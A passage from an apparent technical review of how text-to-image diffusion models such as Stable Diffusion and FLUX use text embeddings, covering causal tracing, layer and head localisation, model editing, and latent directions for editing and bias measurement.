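Position-tagged words do well for an embedding with no context. They score 5 to 10 points below the full embedding for Stable Diffusion 3, 8 to 23 points below for FLUX.1, and 24 to 31 points below for FLUX.2. GenEval's object detector gives a similar ranking but smaller losses. The overall score fell from 66.0 to 63.9 for Stable Diffusion 3, rose from 70.4 to 70.7 for FLUX.1, and fell from 82.3 to 71.3 for FLUX.2.

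People were more lenient than Gemma-3. In a study with 25 participants and 30 prompts each from DrawBench and GenEval, participants saw no significant difference for 63% of the DrawBench prompts and preferred the full embedding for 20%. For GenEval, it was 60% and 25%. Participants agreed with Gemma-3 on 61% of the DrawBench prompts and 62% of the GenEval prompts, and with one another on 67% and 73%. Gemma-3 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human judge, but any single judgement is noisy.

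Prompts that asked for written text in the picture were one of two kinds that did badly. Their non-inferiority was only 27% for Stable Diffusion 3, 37% for FLUX.1 and 24% for FLUX.2. Spingarn and colleagues link this to quotation marks. A word inside quotation marks gets a different vector, which signals that the model should write the word rather than draw what it names. Averaging over ordinary sentences removes that signal.

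The other weak point is long prompts. On DPG-Bench, position-tagged words reached 47% for Stable Diffusion 3, 57% for FLUX.1 and 42% for FLUX.2. A plain bag of words reached at most 19%, so position matters far more in a long description than in a short one. (The team gives the average length as 408 words, but Li and colleagues counted 82 tokens, so 408 is probably the number of characters.)

### Dividing the language work

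In the contextless version of "a white box on a black box", the vector for "white" contains little more than the word and its position. When FLUX.1 still puts the white box on top, the image network itself must have determined which box is white. Researchers have traced a circuit that performs a similar computation for spatial relations. Much of what the encoder's upper layers compute is therefore unnecessary for this model.

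Spingarn and colleagues go further and conclude that such models often don't use the context at all, but their experiment doesn't show that. A model can use context when it is available and still manage without it, and FLUX.1 [schnell] does use some. If it ignored context, the word "table" couldn't turn a swimming pool into a billiard table, and replacing the vector for "pool" wouldn't fix the picture. It seems more likely that the encoder and the image network both work out how the words relate, and that either one alone is often enough.

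Older models lack this ability. With position-tagged words on DrawBench, non-inferiority was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for Stable Diffusion XL, and the pictures had nothing to do with the prompts. Spingarn and colleagues attribute this to the U-Net. But both models also use CLIP, whose end token normally summarises the prompt, and contextless embeddings lack that summary. The missing summary can't explain the whole failure either, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 still followed prompts to some extent when Yi and colleagues zeroed its end tokens.

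To separate the effect of the image network from that of the encoder, Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer with the same frozen T5 encoder. Both had 30 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 tiny pictures of coloured shapes, with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". With position-tagged words, the transformer reached a non-inferiority rate of 67.6% and the U-Net 26.3%, so the type of image network clearly matters here. The U-Net's rate is still far above those of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, so CLIP may account for part of their collapse, though toy pictures are a weak basis for comparison.

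FLUX.2 doesn't fit a simple trend of newer image networks needing less from the encoder. Without context, it mainly loses the ability to keep two things apart. Its GenEval score for prompts with two objects fell from 92.7 to 58.9, and its score for giving two objects the right colours fell from 66.8 to 49.5. Its counting score fell by only 3 points, and its single-object score didn't fall.

Nobody has tested why. One possible reason is FLUX.2's encoder, Qwen3, a language model that processes text from left to right. In "a red cube and a blue ball", the vector for "ball" can already contain information from "blue" and all the earlier words, so an image network trained on such vectors may have learned to rely on that information. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 also receive vectors from T5, which mostly keeps items separate, so their image networks may have had to learn to do more of the combining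 themselves. Alternatively, averaging may damage the template tokens, which receive most of the attention that FLUX.2's image positions give to text. Training the same transformer once with T5 and once with Qwen3, then removing the context from both, would show whether the encoder is responsible.

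## Finding the layers, heads and steps where words act

The vector for "cube" goes into every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, but it probably matters more in some layers and steps than in others. Researchers look for the places that matter by changing one thing at a time, such as a layer, an attention head or a range of steps. Their results depend a good deal on whether they restore a word's information to a damaged run or remove it from a working one.

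### Causal tracing

Causal tracing puts the information back. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models and applied it to Stable Diffusion. The method compares three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Generate a picture for a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and save each layer's activations.
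2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before they enter the text encoder, so that the style disappears.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one layer's activations with those from the clean run. For a layer of the U-Net, do this at every denoising step.

The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches the original prompt, then shows how much of the style came back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corrupted picture scores 0.20. If restoring one layer raises the score to 0.29 and restoring another raises it to 0.21, their effects are 0.09 and 0.01. The team set the threshold for a successful restoration using people's ratings of pictures for ten prompts per attribute.

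The tests covered 70 layers of the U-Net and the 12 blocks of the CLIP encoder, with prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions. In the U-Net, many layers could restore the picture, especially in the half that enlarges the latent grid. A few restored only one attribute. The first self-attention layer restored only style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, while self-attention and convolutional layers had more.

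That seems odd, because text can enter this U-Net only through cross-attention. The likely explanation is that clean activations carry much more than the word. They come from a run whose latent is already turning into a Van Gogh house, so copying a convolutional layer also copies part of that picture. Restoring some layers could even bring the picture back after the team had added noise to the entire text embedding. A successful restoration therefore shows that a layer's activations contain the concept, but not that the word enters there or that the layer's weights store what Van Gogh's style looks like.

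In the text encoder, repairs worked only in the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). This may be because the end-of-text token takes in information from "Gogh" as the two pass through the layers. A repair to "Gogh" in the first layer can still reach the end-of-text token, but by the tenth layer that token has already absorbed the corrupted version.

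Basu and colleagues checked the location by editing the model. They changed one weight matrix in the first self-attention layer so that an artist's name produced the same output as a more generic phrase. This removed the artist's style, but the same edit in any of the other 11 layers did not. The method also updated facts: for prompts about the US president, the images' match with "Donald Trump" fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their match with "Joe Biden" rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The first layer is clearly a good place to control the model, but so would be any point on which all the later layers depend.

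### Changing the prompt in a few layers

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single decisive location again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) or DeepFloyd IF. SDXL combines two CLIP encoders and DeepFloyd uses T5, so they suggest that such a location arises only when a model relies on a single CLIP encoder. Tracing the U-Nets was also less informative, since only about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore a concept and no layer of DeepFloyd had a strong effect.

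The team's new method, LocoGen, removes information instead. It gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers the embedding of an altered prompt, such as "a painting" without Van Gogh's name, and gives the other layers the original. If the picture loses the style, those layers controlled it. LocoGen searches for the smallest group of layers that has this effect. Testing only adjacent layers shortens the search, because the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 form 120 possible pairs but only 15 adjacent ones.

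The table gives the first layer of each controlling group. "Facts" are associations such as who the British monarch is.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Each group has two or three layers in the Stable Diffusion models, and three to five of the 70 layers in SDXL. Five people compared 132 pairs of normal and altered pictures and confirmed the expected change in 93% of their judgements.

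Causal tracing and LocoGen results for cross-attention seem to conflict because the methods test different things. Suppose Van Gogh's style appears only when layers 8 and 9 both receive the name "Van Gogh". Restoring either layer alone won't bring the style back, so causal tracing can miss both. Removing the name from both layers removes the style, so LocoGen finds them.

In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers varied from prompt to prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president. Editing the weights in those layers didn't work well. The edit changes how the layers treat the subject's last token, and Basu and colleagues point out that T5 also spreads information about the subject over other tokens. This fits the later finding that T5 can put a word's meaning in any of that word's tokens.

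### Rewriting the model's defaults

Prompts leave most details open, and the model fills them in with defaults. For example, "a pack of roses" usually produces red ones. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) changed such defaults in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by editing only the matrices that compute keys and values in cross-attention, which hold 2.2% of the image network's parameters.

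Their method, TIME, encodes two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". In the second prompt, the vector for "roses" has taken in information from "blue". TIME then adjusts the matrices so that the plain "roses" produces the key and value that the blue "roses" produced before. For the key matrix W, it finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − kᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

Here cᵢ is the vector of token i in the plain prompt, kᵢ* is the key of the same token in the blue prompt, and λ sets how strongly the method penalizes changes to the matrix. The minimum has an exact formula, so the edit needs no training and takes about 0.4 seconds.

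With single numbers in place of matrices, the solution is W′ = (λW + k*c) / (λ + c²). Suppose W = 2 and c = 1, so the old key is 2, and let the desired key k* be 3. With λ = 0.1 the new key is 2.91, and with λ = 10 it is only 2.09. A small λ brings the new key closer to the desired one, but it also changes the keys of other words more.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits with 24 images per prompt. One edit made "a dog" green, and the edit should also affect "a puppy" but not "a cat". They used CLIP to check whether each image matched the desired description.

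| Desired result | Unedited model | After the edit | Unedited model, attribute in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt changes ("a dog") | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Related prompts change ("a puppy") | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Neighbouring prompts stay the same ("a cat") | 90.1% | 68.3% | – |

The edit carries over to images of puppies, but it also affects some images of cats. Edits to social defaults spread similarly. Editing "software developer" to show more women also produced more female CEOs. Separate edits for each profession raised the share of women among CEOs from 4% to 35% and among farmers from 2% to 50%, but the edit for teachers overshot, lowering the share from 85% to 35%.

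Changing the cross-attention weights is therefore enough to replace a default, such as the redness of roses. It is less certain that those weights stored the default originally, because CLIP's vector for "roses" may already contain it. TIME edits only cross-attention and the 2023 method edited only the text encoder, yet both changed what a name or noun produces, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model originally stored the association.

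### Blocks of a diffusion transformer

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the prompt-swapping test to FLUX, SANA and PixArt-α, an early diffusion transformer that still uses cross-attention. They first rank the blocks by how much a name contributes to the image positions:

contribution = ‖Σₕ Aₕ vₕ Wₕ‖

For each head h, A is the attention weight that an image position gives to the token, v is the token's value, and W is the matrix that converts the head's output for the rest of the network. The formula includes the value, so it avoids one weakness of attention maps, which show only the weights.

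The highest-ranked blocks then receive a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert", while all other blocks receive the original. The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA and were more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, changing the prompt in the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more readily than animals. In PixArt-α, changing it in four blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles tested, but Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12.

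Such tests also need to cover FLUX's pooled text vector, which *SHIFT* (2026) describes as a separate route for the prompt. Unless a researcher swaps this vector too, some information about Batman can still reach the model.

In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader survey on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 [dev] and Qwen-Image. They used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, with five seeds each. They altered one block at a time by skipping it, setting its text activations to zero or doubling them. A vision-language model then answered questions about the images.

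Skipping one of the first or last few blocks did the most damage, while skipping most middle blocks made little difference. Setting the text to zero was usually worse than skipping the whole block, especially in roughly the first 20 blocks. This may be because a skipped block passes the text on unchanged, while zeroing the text leaves little of it for later blocks to use. Zeroing the text in late blocks had much less effect on how well the picture matched the prompt, which fits the earlier evidence that late heads in Qwen-Image mainly refine the picture. Qwen-Image was the most robust of the three models, with serious damage only in its first and last few layers.

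Strengthening the text in a selected range of blocks raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's GenEval score from 66.4 to 71.6. Similar blocks affected colour, shape and spatial relations, with no sign of a separate block for colour.

Testing one block at a time can make the middle of the network look less important than it is. *TexTailor* found that most middle blocks were individually dispensable, but *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that when all the middle single-stream blocks were missing, the images still looked plausible but their content no longer matched the request. These blocks seem to build up the meaning together, with enough overlap that the others can compensate when one is missing.

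### Heads that respond to a concept

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 34 visual concepts, such as colour, material and animals. GPT-4o helped to choose the concepts and supplied ten words for each. The team then generated 2,100 pictures, and at each of the 50 denoising steps, every head went through the same procedure:

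1. Pick one word at random for each concept, such as "white" for colour.
2. Compute the head's attention maps for all 34 words over the current state of the picture.
3. Average each map over the image positions, and give one point to the concept with the highest average.

Each head assigns 105,000 points in this way. A concept's head relevance vector lists the points the concept received from each of the 128 heads, rescaled to average 1.

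Most of the 34 words don't occur in the prompt, so the vectors show what a head responds to, not how it affects the image. To test that effect, Park and colleagues multiplied the heads' maps for the prompt's words by −2, adding one head at a time. When they began with the heads most relevant to materials, a copper object had lost its copper look after 11 heads. When they began with the least relevant, it kept that look until they had changed 71. The result was similar in SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads. A sofa disappeared after they changed 211 heads starting with the most relevant, but remained until they had changed 711 starting with the least relevant. The ranking clearly reflects how much the heads affect the image. But a factor of −2 pushes the image away from the word, so these numbers don't show how many heads the model needs to generate copper.

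The vectors can also help correct misinterpretations of ambiguous words. For example, Stable Diffusion may draw the plant when "lavender" is meant as a colour. The team rescaled the word's map in every head by twice the head's score for colour minus its score for plants. Human judges found that this method reduced misinterpretations from 63.0% to 15.9% across ten prompts that the model often misinterprets, with ten seeds each. The text embedding stayed the same, so it must have contained enough information for both meanings, and the weighting of the heads helped to decide between them.

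The team also calculated separate vectors for each step. These 1,700 vectors grouped by concept rather than by step, so heads seem to keep their specialities throughout a run.

### A circuit for spatial relations

Explaining how a model places one object above another takes more than finding a head that responds to "above". Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) worked out most of that process in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* by training models small enough to analyze in detail.

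The 10,000 training pictures each show two different shapes (circles, squares or triangles), one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions, such as "red square is above blue circle", use eight spatial relations in several wordings and leave out each colour word half the time. The image network is a diffusion transformer with cross-attention, and its largest version has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

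The team trained it with different text encoders, including T5 and one that gave every token a fixed random vector plus a signal for its position, so the vector for "circle" contained no information about the other words. Both versions learned the task, with relation accuracies of 81% for T5 and 84% for random vectors. Without the position signal, accuracy was only 21%, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" then give the image network the same set of vectors.

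**Placing the object.** In the model with random vectors, one head in the third layer, L2H8 (numbered from zero), connects the first object's image positions to the relation word. Its queries depend on where a position is in the picture, and its keys depend on the relation. For "above", the attention scores are highest at the top and fall smoothly towards the bottom. At the first denoising step, while the image is still noise, the head uses this gradient to mark where the first object should go.

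L4H3, a head in the fifth layer, becomes active later, around steps 4 to 8 of 14. Marked positions attend to the matching shape word, such as "square", and the head passes them the information needed to draw that shape.

The team removed each head's attention to the relevant words. Removing L2H8's attention to the relation word reduced relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, and removing L4H3's attention to the shape word reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads' attention had little effect. The smaller drop for shapes suggests that the model has other ways to get shape information.

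To show that the two heads work in sequence, Wang and colleagues fed L2H8's output and position information directly into L4H3. The marked positions then attended to "square". Without L2H8's output, their attention showed no clear pattern. This is stronger evidence than removing each head separately, because it tests the connection between them.

The network trained with T5 learned a different circuit. Hiding the relation word from the image network had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered relation accuracy by 50%, because T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for that shape. The team estimated the part of the vector that stands for each relation, then subtracted the "lower left" part and added three times the "lower right" part. The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

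This circuit failed when the wording changed slightly. The table gives relation accuracy for the original format and for three versions with "the", and includes results for a model trained with CLIP.

| Prompt format | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| square is above the circle | 86% | 50% | 78% |
| square above the circle | 84% | 40% | 77% |
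| the square is above the circle | 83% | 53% | 79% |

The T5 model still drew the right shapes and colours, slightly more often than before. But "the" shifts T5's vector for the second shape in directions that the image network uses for spatial relations. In the second format, this moved the objects relative to each other by an average of about 34 pixels horizontally and 25 vertically, in a picture 128 pixels wide.

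Wang and colleagues conclude that reading everything from one word's vector makes a model fragile. The CLIP results count against this as a general rule, because that model also reads the relation mainly from the second shape word, yet adding "the" does not harm it. The problem may be more specific to how this small network learned to use T5's output, since no training caption had "the" before a shape. A large model is trained on many examples of both wordings.

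The team also suggests that the text encoder could be the main bottleneck for spatial relations in real models. But large pretrained transformers such as FLUX.1 follow short prompts almost as well when the encoder's context is removed, so they must be able to work out many relations themselves, much as the random-vector model does. PixArt-Sigma, the one pretrained model that Wang and colleagues examined, seems to get spatial information from both the relation word and the nouns. For "A dog is on the left of a human", most of it came from the relation word. This result comes from a single prompt, and the model had meaningful accuracy on only eight of 30 object pairs, but it suggests that circuits other than the toy model's T5 circuit can develop with a pretrained encoder.

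### When the text takes effect

A diffusion model forms an image's composition before its details, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the noise. Random noise is about equally strong at every spatial frequency, while most of an image's strength lies in the low frequencies, which define its broad shapes. Broad shapes therefore remain visible longest as noise is added and appear first during generation.

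To see when the words matter, the team again replaced a prompt's end-of-text tokens with those from a different prompt, but only at the start of the run, and then restored the original ones. A few early steps with the swapped tokens gave the picture much of the other prompt's content. In another test, they withheld the whole prompt at first and supplied it later. Most of the resemblance to the normal picture depended on having the text during the first 20 of 50 steps.

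The most detailed results come from the opposite test, which drops the prompt partway through and finishes the image without it. The table gives CLIP scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for 30,000 MS-COCO captions.

| Steps with text, of 50 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| 40 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| 30 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| 20 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 |
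| 10 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

Removing the text for the last 30 steps lowers Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by only half a point. It also saves 27% of the generation time, because guidance no longer needs a second pass through the network. How long PixArt-α needs the text depends heavily on the sampler, the program that turns noise predictions into steps. With DDIM, the sampler used in the table, PixArt-α seems to need the text for much longer than Stable Diffusion does. With DPM-Solver and 25 steps, it scored 30.7 with text throughout and still scored 29.4 with text in only the first ten.

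The team's explanation is that the prompt becomes redundant as the latent comes to match the text. The predictions with and without the prompt become more alike, so guidance has less difference to amplify. The CLIP score is too coarse to show whether the late steps still need the text for small details. Dropping the prompt also switches off guidance, so the test can't separate the effect of removing the text from the effect of removing guidance.

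### Running these searches with DreamReader

A full search over layers, heads and steps takes thousands of runs, and most papers come with code for only one method and model. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source toolkit with a single interface for several methods. The user specifies the model, prompts, layers and steps in a configuration file. The toolkit can then scale, remove or corrupt activations and rank the locations by their effect. It can also add learned directions, transfer activations between models and train sparse autoencoders, and it records the seeds and settings of each run.

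In one demonstration, Prakash and colleagues tried to add spectacles to people and characters in SDXL-Turbo images. They trained a small adjustment to the cross-attention activations on about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles, and repeated this for different parts of the U-Net. The adjustment worked for "a photo of Simba" in the layers that shrink the latent grid, but for "a photo of Jack Sparrow" it worked best in the layers that enlarge the grid. These are only a few example pictures, but like the DeepFloyd results, they suggest that the best place to intervene can depend on the prompt as well as the model.

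## Finding a latent direction for a concept

Once researchers know where a word acts, they can change the activations there without changing the prompt. For "old", they would look for one vector that makes any person in the picture look older when added to the activations. Such a vector is called a latent direction, and a user can add more or less of it.

### Where to look

Researchers have looked for directions in four main places.

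- **The text embedding.** *ELROND* (2026) describes adding a direction d to the vector of one token, e′ = e + λd, where λ is the strength. In "a man and a child", this could age the man but not the child. In models that rely on CLIP, the effect may be limited because the end-of-text token carries much of the prompt's content. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes a trained variant, Prompt Sliders, which learns a new text vector for each concept and scales its contribution.
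- **The starting noise.** Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, warn that editing the noise directly tends to distort the image or change the wrong thing.
- **The narrowest layer of a U-Net.** Kwon and colleagues named this layer's activations h-space. The grid is smallest there, so each position covers a large part of the picture.
- **The attention outputs of a diffusion transformer.** Transformers have no narrow layer, so Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, edit what the attention layers pass on.

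### The simplest recipe

The basic method needs only pairs of prompts that differ in one word:

1. Run "a portrait of a person" and "a portrait of an old person" with the same seed, and save the activations of one layer at one denoising step.
2. Subtract the first set of activations from the second.
3. Repeat this with many seeds and average the differences. The average is the direction, v.
4. Generate a new picture, replacing the layer's activations h with h + λv. Try several values of λ, including negative ones.

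In this invented example, the layer has only two numbers.

| Seed | Without "old" | With "old" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (5, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (4, 3) | (4, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Average | | | (3, 0) |

The second number goes up for one seed and down for another, so the changes cancel in the average. If a new picture has the activation (1, 3), a strength of 0.5 changes it to (2.5, 3) and a strength of 1 changes it to (4, 3). A strength of −1 changes it to (−2, 3), which should make the person look younger.

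The seed has to be the same within each pair. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) point out in *Decoding Diffusion* that activations depend on the seed and the step as well as the prompt. Subtracting the "without" activation for seed 2 from the "with" activation for seed 1 would give (5, −2), which mixes the effect of "old" with the difference between two unrelated pictures.

### Testing a direction

The recipe always produces a vector, even if the layer has nothing to do with age. A useful direction should pass three tests:

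- **Graded effect.** More strength should give more of the attribute, and negative strength should give less. An attribute that appears suddenly at one strength suggests that the vector has pushed the model into a different picture.
- **Transfer.** The vector should work with seeds and prompts that played no part in finding it. A direction from portraits should also age "a doctor" and "a barista".
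- **Little change elsewhere.** The person's identity, clothes and background should stay much the same. This needs separate measurements, because a score for age can rise while everything else changes too.

Each test also needs a random vector of the same length for comparison, as changes to attention weights need a random change of the same size.

### h-space

Kwon and colleagues added a vector Δh to the activations in the narrowest layer, so that h became h + Δh. They first had to solve a problem with the sampler, which uses each noise prediction twice. It estimates the finished picture, P, and then adds a term, D, that points back towards the current noisy image. Kwon and colleagues showed that a change in the noise prediction nearly cancels out between the two. They therefore used the altered prediction for P and the original one for D:

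x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P(ε(x_t | Δh)) + D(ε(x_t))

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, ε is the noise prediction, and α_{t−1} is set by the noise schedule.

A small network finds Δh for a smile. It was trained to change the picture to match the change in CLIP's vector from "face" to "smiling face". Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. The image model stayed frozen.

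They report that h-space passes most of the tests above:

- A Δh optimised for one face also made other faces smile. Averaging the vectors from 20 images gave almost the same result.
- Scaling Δh changed the strength of the smile. Negative values also worked, although the network had never trained on them.
- Adding the vectors for two or three attributes combined their effects.
- One vector, averaged over the steps as well as the images, worked nearly as well as a separate vector for each step.
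- A random vector of the same length left the picture realistic and changed it only a little. Random changes of matching size to the noise prediction severely distorted it.

This evidence is mostly example pictures. In a separate study, 80 people compared the h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the h-space edits 95% of the time for ordinary face attributes but only 63% of the time for changes outside the training data, such as turning a face into a Pixar character.

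Kwon and colleagues used separate image models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, none of which took a text prompt. They used text only to train the directions, through CLIP. They left open whether h-space would work the same way in Stable Diffusion. They also noted that their edits rarely changed the overall style or the objects around the main one.

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, also worked mainly with a face model without prompts. They found that adding Δh to both P and D still works, with a weaker effect but only one pass through the network per step. When they swapped the h-space activations of two faces and kept the noise fixed, features such as gender moved between the images but the backgrounds did not. The U-Net's skip connections carry information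 around its narrow layer, so h-space can't hold everything about the picture.

Later work extends h-space to models with prompts. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that different artists' styles form separate clusters in the h-space of a latent diffusion model at several noise levels. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that activation directions stay aligned across the middle and late steps. This supports the earlier finding of consistency but doesn't cover the first steps, when the prompt matters most.

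### Pairs, automatic discovery and training

**Labelled pairs.** Haas and colleagues generated faces and scored them with a classifier for 40 attributes. For each attribute, they averaged the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring faces. This is the same calculation as in the simple recipe, with labelled pictures instead of prompts. A few examples were enough to find a stable smile direction in h-space, but the same method needed more than 200 in the starting noise. What each direction represents is known from the start, but the method can find only attributes that someone has labelled.

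Other methods look for directions first and name them afterwards. Haas and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a collection of activations varies most. In images of faces, the main directions changed pose, gender, age and smile. To find smaller changes, they calculated which shifts in h-space most alter the predicted noise for a single picture. These shifts opened and closed the mouth and eyes, and had similar effects on other faces. The principal components were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, probably because those pictures are less neatly aligned than faces.

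*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) finds directions in the noisy latent itself, using the network's internal features as a guide. Each direction is specific to one image and one denoising step, so it is harder to reuse.

Automatic methods can also find directions that mean nothing. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a set of shifts together with a second network that learned to identify each shift and its strength from the original and shifted pictures. This encourages the shifts to have clearly different effects. But on handwritten digits, the system at first learned to turn every digit into a fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the shifts easy to recognise. The researchers had to add a third network that penalised unrealistic pictures.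 People then named the remaining directions by looking at examples.

**Training.** Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a direction in the model's weights instead of its activations. For an age slider, they train an adapter so that the model's noise prediction for "person" moves towards "old person" and away from "young person":

new prediction = ε(person) + η · [ε(old person) − ε(young person)]

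η sets how far the prediction moves. The adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + αBA, where B and A are much smaller matrices and α is the slider's position. Because BA multiplies the layer's input, the amount added differs for each activation, unlike with a fixed vector.

Gandikota and colleagues tested the sliders on 30 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, with 2,500 edited images per concept. The table compares the sliders with the attention-map copying of Hertz and colleagues on four of these concepts. The first score is how much the edit increases the image's CLIP match with the desired description, and LPIPS is how much the image differs visually from the original.

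| Concept | Rise in CLIP, slider | Rise in CLIP, map copying | LPIPS, slider | LPIPS, map copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Hair | 5.59 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Rusty | 7.60 | 7.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The sliders have a similar or stronger effect while changing the picture less. This is probably partly because they are off during the first steps, which determine the composition. The low LPIPS scores therefore don't show that the direction itself preserves the composition.

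Sliders can also be trained on pairs of images, which helps with attributes that are hard to describe, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses before-and-after pairs to train a small adapter that turns the lights in a scene on or off depending on its sign. The disadvantage is that each new concept needs its own training run. Training may also teach the model something new, so compared with an average of existing activations, a trained slider is weaker evidence that the model already represented the concept as a direction.

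### How entangled attributes show up

A direction for glasses may also make people look older, because people with glasses tend to be older in the training pictures. To detect such side effects, researchers can measure attributes that the direction is not supposed to change. Haas and colleagues did this for five attributes, using CLIP to score 100 random faces before and after each edit, and repeated the test with ten seeds. The table shows the average change for three of their directions. The "corrected" rows show the same directions after a step meant to separate the attributes.

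| Direction added | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.48 | **0.32** | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, corrected | 0.22 | **0.38** | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 | 0.40 | **0.74** | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, corrected | 0.02 | 0.38 | **0.59** | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Hat | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.66 | **0.41** |
| Hat, corrected | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.44** |

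The original glasses direction changed the scores for age and gender about twice as much as the score for glasses, but it would have seemed successful to anyone who checked only the glasses score.

The correction removes the part of one direction that overlaps with another:

v_new = v₁ − (v₁ · v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

Suppose the glasses direction is (3, 1) and the age direction is (0, 2). Their dot product is 2, and the squared length of the age direction is 4, so the formula subtracts half of the age direction, (0, 1), from the glasses direction. This leaves (3, 0), which has no component along the age direction.

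The correction worked very well for hats. For glasses, it removed most of the effect on age and gender, but the effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. The age direction still changed the glasses score by 0.38. Removing the overlap between two vectors evidently doesn't guarantee that they affect the picture separately. Some of the remaining change may also come from CLIP, which could itself associate age with glasses.

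Gandikota and colleagues try to prevent the problem during training. For an age slider, they repeat the comparison for several races, naming the same race in both prompts, so that race can't account for the difference between old and young. A researcher using the simple recipe can take the same precaution by pairing "an old woman" with "a young woman" and "an old man" with "a young man", in equal numbers. The precaution only helps with attributes that the researcher already suspects.

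### Using directions to measure social bias

Entanglement makes editing harder, but it can also show what a model associates with a word. If "a doctor" lies closer to "a male doctor" than to "a female doctor" in h-space, the model may treat doctors as male by default. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) automates this test for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

SCALEX gets h-space activations directly from prompts, without training a direction for each concept. Although a trained direction works at many denoising steps, raw activations vary a good deal from step to step. SCALEX therefore adds an adapter that lets the model predict the finished image in one pass, and it keeps the activations from that pass. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this produces a vector of 81,920 numbers for each prompt in about 1.1 seconds.

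Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten prompts for each of ten professions, such as "A doctor examining an X-ray in a radiology room", then made a male and a female version of each. They compared the three vectors:

Δ = d(female, neutral) − d(male, neutral)

Here d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way. A positive Δ means the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. As a check, they generated pictures from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to classify the people in them. CLIP's labels matched human labels on 96% of 1,800 pictures.

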